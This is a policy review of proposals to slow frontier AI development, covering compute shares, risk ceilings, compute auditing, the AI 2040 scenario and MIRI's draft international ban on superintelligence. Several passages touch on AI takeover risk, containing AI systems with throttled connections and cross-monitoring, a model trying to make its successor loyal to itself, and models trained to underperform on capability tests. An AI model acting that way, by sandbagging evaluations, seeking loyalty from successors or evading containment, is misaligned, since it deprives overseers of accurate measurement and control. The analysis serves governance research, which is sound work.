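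In the simulation, constant shares add most of their extra time at fairly low levels of capability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one step in capability takes 12 months early on, and that a step of the same size takes one month once AI does the research. If the compute limit cuts the speed of research to a third, the steps take 36 months and three months, so the limit adds two years to the early step but only two months to the late one.

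The model-age rule has the opposite pattern, allowing faster progress than the compute shares do at first and slower progress later. While progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one, so companies lose little by using it. When a step takes a month, a nine-month-old model is nine steps behind.

The group prefers to gain time late in AI development, when it expects haste to be most dangerous and when AI systems could help with alignment and governance. It would adjust the compute shares as AI advanced, based on capability measurements, but a government that began with shares of 70% and 25% would have only 5% left to take away.

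A fixed percentage also becomes less strict as companies buy more chips. If a company's compute tripled every year, roughly as OpenAI's compute budget did in 2026, 10% of its compute would exceed 66% of the original total in less than two years. Some of that growth might only offset an increase in the compute that research requires. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett studied 36 improvements used in two language models and found that the compute needed to develop the most compute-intensive ones doubled every year. He nevertheless doubts that compute caps would be enough by themselves.

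Later posts from the group estimate the delay from several milder measures. Larsen and Dean cover a compute cap. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) covers Anthropic's recent steps and Amodei's proposed waiting period, which is a shorter version of the model-age rule.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Capability research capped at 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year before an intelligence explosion |
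| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months before AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months before it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same two milestones |
| Starting pretraining six weeks late, while research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |

The waiting periods probably delay the later milestone by more than their own length because companies have to wait again with each new generation. If the effect grew in proportion to the wait, a nine-month wait would delay the automation of white-collar work by more than a year, though the simulated effect may not be proportional over that range.

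Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. He generously assumes that companies apply the waiting period to every small improvement, and he thinks the simulation slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. All the estimates come from people who favour slowing down and concern systems that nobody has built. They are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates. For example, even if the estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay is several times too low, the delay would matter little while research continued.

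### A ceiling on risk

The risk ceiling would limit the danger directly, since time is only a means to safety. The government would appoint several outside organisations and give them the same access as a company's employees. Each organisation would estimate the risk the company would create over a coming period, and the government would compare a weighted average of these estimates with the ceiling. The organisations would have to make the estimates in advance because a failure could be irreversible.

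In the AI Futures Project's example, AI development at full speed takes 18 months to get from Automated Coder to a system that dominates top human experts at almost every intellectual task, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%. The group supposes that a risk ceiling could reduce this chance to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. It estimates that, with three frontier companies, a 40% chance comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

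Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through all of them safely is 0.99⁵⁴, or about 58%, which leaves a 42% chance of takeover.

But the dangerous period lasts 18 months only at full speed, and the ceiling is supposed to slow development down. If the period lasted 30 months, a risk of 1% per company per month would add up to about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a ceiling below 0.6%. A regulator therefore has to know how long the dangerous period will last to limit the total risk with a monthly ceiling.

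The group admits that even 1% is "enormously high". By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group accepts this risk because it expects a lower figure to be very hard to achieve while AI changes so quickly and other countries keep developing it.

Nearly every number in the example is a judgement. Engineers can test aircraft parts many times and examine past crashes, but no AI takeover has happened. Competent assessors could easily disagree by a factor of ten, and the result would then depend on whose estimate got the most weight. METR's existing risk report on frontier companies contains no numerical estimates.

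Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. One possible sign is that a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, but this is vague and people may dispute it. The deaths of a billion people would be unmistakable, though by then governments might have lost the power to intervene.

Still, a risk ceiling gives a company a reason to withdraw a dangerous model, which compute limits do not. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the company should withdraw the model until it has a remedy, because working more slowly would leave the problem in place. The ceiling could also make it worthwhile to use an AI design that is safer but ten times less efficient, because the lower risk would let the company keep developing.

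However, companies would put heavy pressure on the assessors, and the short assessment periods might lead companies to neglect long-term alignment research. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares apply equally to all frontier companies, so abuses would be easier to spot. By December, Lifland preferred caps on research compute to rules that block models without adequate safety measures.

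### Checking where the compute goes

The group would enforce the limits mainly by embedding auditors in the companies. For the customer share, it thinks interviews with potential whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh, but it would still prefer auditors who can check the records. The model-age rule would require more work from auditors because it depends on what each model is used for.

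Larsen and Dean describe how compute accounting might work. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which type of chip and for how long. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. Staff and AI systems would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, counting work that served both safety and capability as capability work. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

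The longer online version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* also calls for descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not counted as capability work. This would expose some crude relabelling. But the method depends on distinguishing capability work from other work, which the August proposal tried to avoid through the publication of safety research, and a company can misclassify borderline projects without anyone lying.

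Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not withstand the incentives to cheat under a real slowdown. They argue that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company allowed 5% for capability work could be using 11%. The same error would matter much less under the 15% cap in their own plan.

Companies could also game the capability tests the government used to adjust the shares. The tests would include private questions, which are harder to prepare for. Catching models trained to underperform would require the same inside access as checking the compute accounts.

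This access was still voluntary in 2026. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's post warned that a company could cooperate while the findings had little effect on it, then restrict access when an audit threatened its training. A bank cannot do this because its examiners have a legal right to enter. AI auditors would need a similar right before the government relied on them.

### Legal authority

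The group claims that the US government could impose pacing immediately, with little further preparation. A third commenter objected that no federal law mentions shares of compute or limits on frontier training. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct industrial production, but Congress wrote it to make factories produce more. The Supreme Court had also recently ruled 6–3 that a different emergency law did not authorise peacetime tariffs. The commenter expected a new law and its rules to take four to six years.

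Other readers replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. It could probably pass a simple halt that quickly, but probably not a detailed system of compute accounts. So the group's order makes some political sense after all, at least if a disaster comes first. But an emergency law might be badly drafted. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice, and that policymakers will choose a flawed version unless somebody works out the mechanisms beforehand.

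Without a disaster, President Trump's opposition is a serious obstacle. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it would normally need in the Senate, but doubts that a strong one could survive a veto. He is more hopeful about popular measures, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft before they train more powerful ones. This requirement would be a narrow limit with a clear condition for lifting it, and it would make a later slowdown safer.

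The group thinks an agreement among the companies might replace federal enforcement for some of the options. But according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, such an agreement would raise antitrust problems, and existing exemptions offer only partial protection.

### Whether a national slowdown would help China

The most common objection is that China would keep going and take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods, so they would slow down too.

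Chinese companies can copy capabilities through *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. They can also buy training data more cheaply after American companies have shown that it works, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the US so closely. *America First*, an essay on Substack, suggests that pacing US models might therefore slow progress worldwide without a treaty, but calls this speculation.

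If American companies halted completely, China would close the gap in an estimated one year. If they instead continued at half China's speed, and China's speed did not change, China would need two years. But continued American progress would also give Chinese companies more to copy.

The compute gap offers another rough check. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which by itself should produce a lead of about 13 months. If the limits cut capability research from 66% of American compute to 10%, and Chinese companies kept using 66% of theirs, the advantage would fall from 16-fold to about 2.4-fold. If the lead depends logarithmically on this ratio, as is usually assumed, each doubling adds the same number of months, and about four months would remain before counting any gain from copying. The US would have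 some time because its lead would shrink gradually, but limits this strict would use up much of that lead. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on compute or automated research would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

Better defences against copying could change these estimates. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data others harvest from its models by 90 to 99%. If the reduction lasts, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

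The AI Futures Project also argues that racing ahead is a poor way to stay in front while China can steal the results. If companies slowed down and improved their security, the US might have a larger lead when superhuman systems arrived. And if China were about to become dominant, the US could speed up again. But the government would then be removing the limits suddenly, with an overhang in place, just as AI approached its most dangerous level.

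Larsen and Dean think the year gained by a 15% cap would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use that year to set up a more durable system, such as the group's international plan, AI 2040. In December Lifland wrote that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the US lead. He wanted the US to pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing to superintelligence, and then only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

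## The AI 2040 plan and the choice between limiting hardware and software

Lifland wants the US to negotiate an international slowdown, and his group, the AI Futures Project, has described one in detail. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and since revised, is a year-by-year scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Lawfare that many plans prove unworkable when somebody thinks through what would happen if a government tried them. He uses scenarios partly to find such problems.

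A scenario can't show whether a government would adopt the plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the US government in the story makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they naturally would. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the group gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo would still put the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

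### From one halt to another

In the July version, events run roughly in this order:

1. In the late 2020s, the US and China declare their AI computing infrastructure, trace existing chips and take joint control of the supply of new ones.
2. All new training runs stop worldwide. Finished models keep serving customers, and inspectors check that data centres do only inference.
3. The two governments negotiate lasting rules and prepare the means to check them, which are ready in 2030.
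4. In the early 2030s, companies resume training in monitored data centres. Both countries raise a ceiling on capability at the same time and at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s, development stops again, at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of AI systems at that level then work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the systems are aligned, they give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

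Like the group's options for the US, the plan begins with a broad halt and then relaxes it. For about five years, the second halt would keep development within what felipecalerof calls the critical window. During that time, safety would depend mainly on containing the AI systems. According to Astral Codex Ten, data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything the models did. The halt would come before a superintelligence exists because these measures would not contain one.

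The slowdown in this scenario still allows rapid economic change. Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's world economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Countries then hold growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and trading permits.

When training resumes, most of the progress comes from larger training runs. The participating countries, which the scenario calls the Consortium, hold back new algorithms through *total research transparency*. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a researcher at METR, explains that anyone could see nearly everything a company's AI researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Customer data and the models' internal numbers (their *weights*) would stay secret. If a government disliked a method, it could ask the others to ban it.

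Publication should also weaken the motive to invent new methods, because a company could no longer keep them to itself, but this effect may be small. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement reported that Romeo Dean, one of the plan's six authors, had conceded on a podcast that regulation would have to produce most of the slowdown. Another commenter pointed out that researchers have freely published many of the field's most important advances, including the transformer.

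The group says much less about how the countries would decide what to ban or when to raise the ceiling. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says the plan gives plenty of detail on monitoring compute and how each side could punish the other, but almost no procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap in a plan for staged lifting, because two governments that could see each other's research perfectly might still disagree about whether the next step was safe.

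### Why the first halt would end

The group considers a longer stop, which it calls Plan S, a serious alternative, but it prefers to resume development because it expects any agreement to collapse eventually. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The group therefore wants countries to use the time before a collapse to solve alignment, which it thinks requires more capable AI.

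Hidden chips also limit how long the countries can wait. The group estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, since most are in enormous data centres and sales records would reveal many of the others. It calculates that a country training a secret military AI on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Training would also require less computing power over time, until inspectors could no longer find every dangerous run.

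These reasons for moving on also apply to the second halt. Kokotajlo would let it continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment, but by then the treaty would be older and the hidden project would be further along.

### The dry-tinder objection

The main objection to resuming in this way is that compute would pile up in the meantime. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares the plan to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wooden structures to study the fire. The deal holds back software just before it could set off an intelligence explosion, while companies keep building data centres. If the deal collapses, the explosion happens with far more hardware than it would have had without a deal.

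Davidson takes his numbers from the group's own supplements. Compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and about another 100-fold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year with 2030 compute would therefore be 25 times faster (5²) after a collapse in 2033, taking about two weeks. After a collapse in 2040, it would be about 600 times faster (5⁴) and take less than a day.

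Davidson uses the middle of the supplement's range for growth after 2033. The explosion in 2040 would be about 240 times as fast at the low end of that range and about 1,600 times as fast at the high end. The fivefold estimate is less certain, since nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. If each tenfold increase in compute made the explosion only three times faster, a year-long explosion would take about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040, which would still leave governments very little time to respond.

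Unused software would add to the danger, because companies would have published methods that the Consortium had banned, and a country that broke the deal could use all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to try to build superintelligence, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would succeed within a week.

How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. If an ordinary intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction were 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented any explosion, the build-up could cause one. Forethought's objection is therefore strongest for people who are only moderately worried about AI, and a treaty would need the support of many of them.

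### Destroying the extra compute

Kokotajlo describes the same problem in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox. To solve it, he says, both sides must be able to destroy the data centres built after the deal, so that if the deal collapsed, they would return to roughly where they started. The scenario's term for this is *mutually assured compute destruction*.

The US puts its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of the Chinese army, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted messages from the other country. Each country also keeps a reserve of compute in storage, where the other can't threaten it, and this reserve is about as large as the compute it had before the deal.

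First, Forethought doubts that anyone would detect a violation in time. If an intelligence explosion takes a day, inspectors who need several days to confirm it will be too late. A country might also copy its new models and methods to a safe place just before losing its data centres, giving it a head start in rebuilding. Millions of expert-level AI systems could help it search for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson proposes training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, but the people who strengthen the monitoring need AI to do the same kind of search.

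Destruction might also take too long, because a country planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and have troops ready to defend the sites. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the region around its own data centres. Enforcement becomes harder with a third power. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of the US and the rest within reach of China, the US couldn't stop a European project without China's help.

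Davidson worries most about whether a government would actually destroy the data centres of a country that broke the deal. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to lose its own cities in return. Under this plan, the fear of retaliation would instead discourage countries from punishing a violation. If the US broke the deal, China could destroy American data centres only by giving up its own. China would also fall further behind in the race that followed. In 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the US, but after the destruction it would have only a tenth as much.

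Destroying only the chips would not be enough either, because a country that kept its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild. The other side would have to destroy the factories and robots too, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, which cost it far less than such destruction would.

Forethought suggests that governments could make the threat more believable by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. But a single false alarm could ruin the world economy. Governments would also be giving AI systems this power before the date the plan sets for trusting them with nuclear weapons.

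In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily make the situation stable. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when both are sovereign countries that might refuse to host a target or demand a great deal in return. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would bargain too, because the chip industry depends on them.

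All of these problems get worse as compute grows. In 2031 a violation might take months to become dangerous, and destroying the new data centres would be expensive but bearable. By the late 2030s a government might have hours to decide whether to wreck most of its own economy, so the threat to destroy data centres would become less believable as the plan relied on it more.

### Freezing hardware and letting software advance

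Under Davidson's alternative, the countries would instead ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. Compute would not pile up, so a collapse of the deal would be less dangerous, and the countries could more easily slow down or stop again.

The case for scaling up hardware is that the resulting systems are probably easier to understand. A company with plenty of compute can train a very large model that reasons in ordinary text that people can read. To get the same ability from less compute, it might need a model that reasons in internal numbers, known as *neuralese*. Davidson considers readable reasoning a major advantage of Plan A, but he replies that people will eventually have to learn to align systems that use neuralese, and that they could do so with help from less capable AI systems that still reason in text.

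Software also leaks more easily than hardware, which would help covert projects. Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only at large scale, and designing legitimate software and chips for each other so that the software runs badly on anything else. If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, as some evidence from past progress suggests, favouring such methods would take little extra effort. A freeze on hardware would then also slow software progress, because companies would have less compute for experiments.

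Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and he doubts that the AI Futures Project is sure either. He would limit hardware and let software advance first, because that choice is easier to reverse. If researchers found that they couldn't align models that reason in neuralese, governments could allow more data centres. If governments let hardware grow first and then found that they couldn't detect cheating, they would have to persuade companies to destroy enormously valuable property.

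This argument is more convincing about policy than about technology. Governments can't make researchers forget a method the way they can destroy a chip. In the scenario itself, the AI Futures Project relies on compute partly because algorithms are information, so their spread is inherently difficult to stop. If a new method proved dangerous under the software-first approach, every covert project that had learned it would keep it. Building the extra data centres would also take years, a long time if the deal is already in trouble.

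Plan A has a similar problem, because the countries could not withdraw research that companies had already published. A reader of the plan raised this as an argument against total research transparency. Freezing hardware and keeping research secret would avoid both kinds of build-up, but outsiders would lose much of the openness that helps them judge whether an AI system is safe.

### How the group replies

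Davidson raised the problem with the group while the plan was still a draft. In a supplement on the plan's assumptions, Thomas Larsen concludes that building more data centres is a good idea only if three conditions hold. Scaling up quickly must bring large benefits, as it would if covert projects were a serious threat. Countries must be able to check reliably what happens in the data centres, and the threat of destruction must work. Davidson largely agrees with the group on this logic but thinks the last two conditions are less likely to hold than the group does.

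A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a more drastic limit on hardware. The reader suggested that governments with enough political will for Plan A could destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. The reader expected that rebuilding all this and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the agreement if it failed.

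The group replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A" but it wasn't sure. It worried about a covert project with, say, 100,000 chips. Under Plan A such a project would fall far behind the legal ones, but in a world that had given up advanced computing, it might develop algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient as those of 2030 and gain a decisive advantage. The reader thought spies would probably find the project first. Many of its chips might also fail after about five years, with no new ones to replace them.

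The same reader doubted that governments could slow progress in algorithms much, and gave a hypothetical example. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the dataset has also made the AI smarter. By the time the American regulator has discussed this with its Indian counterpart, other companies have copied the idea, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. The reader guessed that rules on algorithms might at best halve the speed of progress. Chips and factories, by contrast, are physical objects, which governments know how to control.

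That objection to Plan A also applies to any version of Davidson's alternative in which regulators have to decide how fast software may improve. Another participant suggested a way around it, called Plan A*, in which governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute and let the shortage by itself slow algorithmic progress. The participant thought this would often gain 15 to 30 years. Someone replied that it was one of about five plans that compete with the one in the scenario.

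Forethought's remaining worry is that China could win the race if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything. Before the deal, the US has about ten times as much compute as China. By 2040, under Plan A, it has less than twice as much, and open research has given China the best algorithms. China's industrial strength would also help it. But the prospect of catching up is one of China's main reasons to sign, so a deal that kept the American lead intact would be harder to negotiate, though safer for the US if it failed.

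### Auditors or new hardware

Whether they limit hardware or software, the US and China would each have to find any chips that the other had not declared, and check that the declared ones were doing permitted work. The dispute is mainly about the second task. Finding undeclared chips is less disputed because few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could compare production and sales records with the declared data centres, and look for hidden data centres in satellite images and electricity use.

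*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment meant to work even if a hostile government runs the data centre. Devices record the data passing through the network, and the operator commits to a record of its work in advance. Inspectors then rerun a random sample of the computations on isolated machines and check whether the results match. This could let inspectors distinguish inference from training without seeing everything.

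Building the equipment would take one or two years, according to Astral Codex Ten. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first version would cost less than $10 billion, and that checks would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Early tests suggest that some parts are difficult. To stop an operator from hiding data for forbidden work, inspectors might want to wipe the memory of a whole rack of servers. When the engineering firm Amodo Design first tried this, the wipe took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Amodo nevertheless argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that such checks are possible and necessary, though it has an interest in the answer because it works on the technology.

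AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments do not need to wait to slow AI development. Under its proposal, *whole-lab inspection*, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could question staff, examine the hardware, and read, but not change, internal messages, code and records of every computing job. AI companies already keep most of these records, and many record their employees' screens and keystrokes. AI systems could search this material for suspicious activity, which inspectors would then examine.

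With that much access, inspectors could enforce narrow rules. They could check whether the jobs using the most compute were capability research, limit how long AI agents work without supervision, and stop agents from starting training runs. They could also allow further training in some areas, such as medicine, and forbid it in others.

The obvious objection is that each country would be giving its trade secrets to its rival. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are already easy to steal, through hacking, bribery or staff who change jobs. That may be true of many research ideas, but a government could still refuse to hand its secrets over. The essay also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads on each other's bases for more than two decades. Unlike counting warheads, though, reading a company's code may teach a rival how to build what it is inspecting.

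Inspectors would also depend on the company's records, which a government determined to cheat could falsify. According to the essay, faking the work of an entire company with foreign inspectors in the building would be extremely difficult. This is plausible, but nobody has tested such inspections against a government. METR's experience shows that present audits allow far less access. According to Planned Obsolescence, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance, and the companies could black out parts of the answers it wanted to publish. A friend of the blog's author compared the process to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

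Under total research transparency, by contrast, compliance would be almost trivial to check, because competitors and independent scientists could inspect the research themselves. Planned Obsolescence predicts that governments will probably have to settle for outside auditors, because full openness would destroy most of the value of the companies' secrets and much of the American lead.

The two methods can be used together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none left the building, and that devices on the chips could later report their location remotely. AI Frontiers itself expects inspections to allow time to develop better technology.

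How good the checks must be depends on what the agreement allows. During a halt with today's amount of compute, a violation would probably take months to give the violator an advantage, so inspectors who found it within weeks could still respond. By the late 2030s under Plan A, they might have less than a day to catch a violation in time. Auditors may therefore be enough to begin a slowdown, but auditors alone could hardly support the threat to destroy compute. A freeze on hardware would let auditors keep doing the job for longer.

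Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. That way, American auditors could practise at home before any foreign inspector arrived. AI Frontiers also expects that China would have a strong incentive to accept mutual inspections if the US slowed down first. It infers this from the dangers both countries face and cites no Chinese official who has said so.

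## An international ban on superintelligence built up in stages

AI 2040 would let companies resume training a few years after the first halt, but the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a stop that could last for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that the US and China would sign first and other countries would join later. Members would not develop superintelligence, or let anyone under their jurisdiction do so, until the world could do it safely. A 2026 version of the paper presents the draft as one way to carry out the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement demanded.

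### Six stages

The draft's authors know that neither government would sign it today, so an appendix describes how the two countries might work up to it:

| Stage | Who acts, and how | What they limit | What the next stage needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | US and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. Both countries start tracking chips and AI research and fund early work on verification. | A few uses, such as being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections | A rough picture of who has which chips |
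| 2. Transparency | The two governments set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance. Other countries begin voluntary disclosures. | Nothing beyond voluntary commitments | Reports that each side has found reliable |
| 3. Negotiation | The US and China lead talks on training, chips and research, and test ways to check what chips are doing. | Little that is binding | Working checks and an agreed text |
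| 4. Agreement | Members set up joint institutions and enforce the full text. | Training, chips and research together | A ban that holds |
| 5. Preparation | The world works on alignment, unemployment, misuse and concentration of power. | The same as in stage 4 | Solutions to these problems |
| 6. Superintelligence | The world puts the solutions into practice. | Safety and coordination measures remain | |

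The last column is an inference, because Scher and colleagues give no formal conditions for moving from one stage to the next. They call the sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. They expect governments to take more demanding steps as political will grows. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists events that could build political will quickly, including a crisis or near miss and a surge of public support for regulation.

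Disclosure widens step by step, but nearly all the binding limits begin together in stage 4. MIRI's researchers are confident that a limit on training alone would fail, so they don't want to wait for that to happen before adding other limits.

### What the full agreement would limit

The draft divides training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They review the code and data beforehand, and the agreement's technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying capabilities.
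- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, members ban training. The technical body may make exceptions for safe purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars.
- Members also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP.

The main ceiling would limit a new general-purpose model to less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which performed near the frontier in 2025, took about three times the permitted amount. Companies could keep running the larger models they already had, but the stricter limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving those models much. Many of them are already public, so governments could not withdraw them.

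In MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, Scher and colleagues explain that they chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. *The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI developer Cohere, raises a common objection to all such thresholds, which is that compute is not the same as capability, and capability is not the same as risk. Scher and colleagues largely accept this. They would rather limit capability directly, but no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

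To enforce the ceiling, members would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. A group is large if it has more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies would keep ownership of their chips. Big data centres could mostly stay where they were, while owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Members would also track new chips from the factory onward and stop production wherever they couldn't track them.

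The figure of 16 chips follows from the thresholds on training. At the low numerical precision often used in training, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sixteen of them working at half that speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with undeclared chips could therefore do a run that ought to be monitored, but would need far longer to do a banned one.

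Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. The authors expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and probably those with 10,000 too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They mention an alternative in which members declare the largest sites within 10 days and smaller ones over the following months. This would give inspectors time to build up their capacity, but also give a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

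### Why the ceiling would have to fall

All these numbers assume the algorithms of 2025. The paper uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same capability out of reach, a ceiling would have to fall equally fast. From 10²⁴ FLOP, it would drop to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and to 10²², the level below which the draft requires no monitoring, after a little over four years.

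The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink too, from 16 H100s to about five after a year and less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers. By those figures, a single home computer would exceed the limit after roughly three and a half to four and a half years, even if home computers got no faster. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor people's own computers and think it would be wrong to try.

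A threefold gain per year is also at the low end of the range in *The Closing Window*, which goes up to 60-fold. At a 60-fold gain per year, the limit would fall below a single H100 in about eight months, though a ceiling on training might slow the gains.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator could prepare for a steady decline in the compute needed by lowering the thresholds on a timetable, but might get no warning of a jump. And if a completely different approach to AI worked with little compute, thresholds based on compute would hardly restrict it.

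### Banning research

The draft therefore restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper in compute
- ways to spread training across many small sites, outside the monitored facilities
- better methods for manufacturing AI chips
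- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would classify such research as either banned or controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general capabilities.

Even an imperfect ban could be useful. If it reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to 1.3-fold, a figure invented for illustration, the limit on unmonitored chips would take more than ten years to shrink to one H100, instead of about two and a half.

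Checking compliance would be hard but perhaps possible. The authors estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people, track where they work, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would also compare the code of each monitored run with a list of approved techniques, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

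These checks work better for large projects than for small ones. The paper acknowledges that a handful of researchers working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers could easily escape notice. Such researchers could also be the most likely to find a method that needs little compute.

### Changing the limits and ending them

The technical body could propose new thresholds, based partly on tests of models trained in the monitored range. If waiting would be dangerous, its director could immediately change the training thresholds, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist only of the US and China, and either could veto any decision.

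The veto makes the ceiling hard to raise, as the authors intend, but also hard to lower permanently. If algorithms kept improving despite the research ban and one country refused to tighten the threshold, a 10²⁴ run would provide three times as much effective compute after a year of deadlock. The deadlock would favour the country that wanted faster progress.

The need for consensus causes a similar problem with inspections. A country could ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it unanimously. Under the draft, the US or China could block an inspection of its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Each country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

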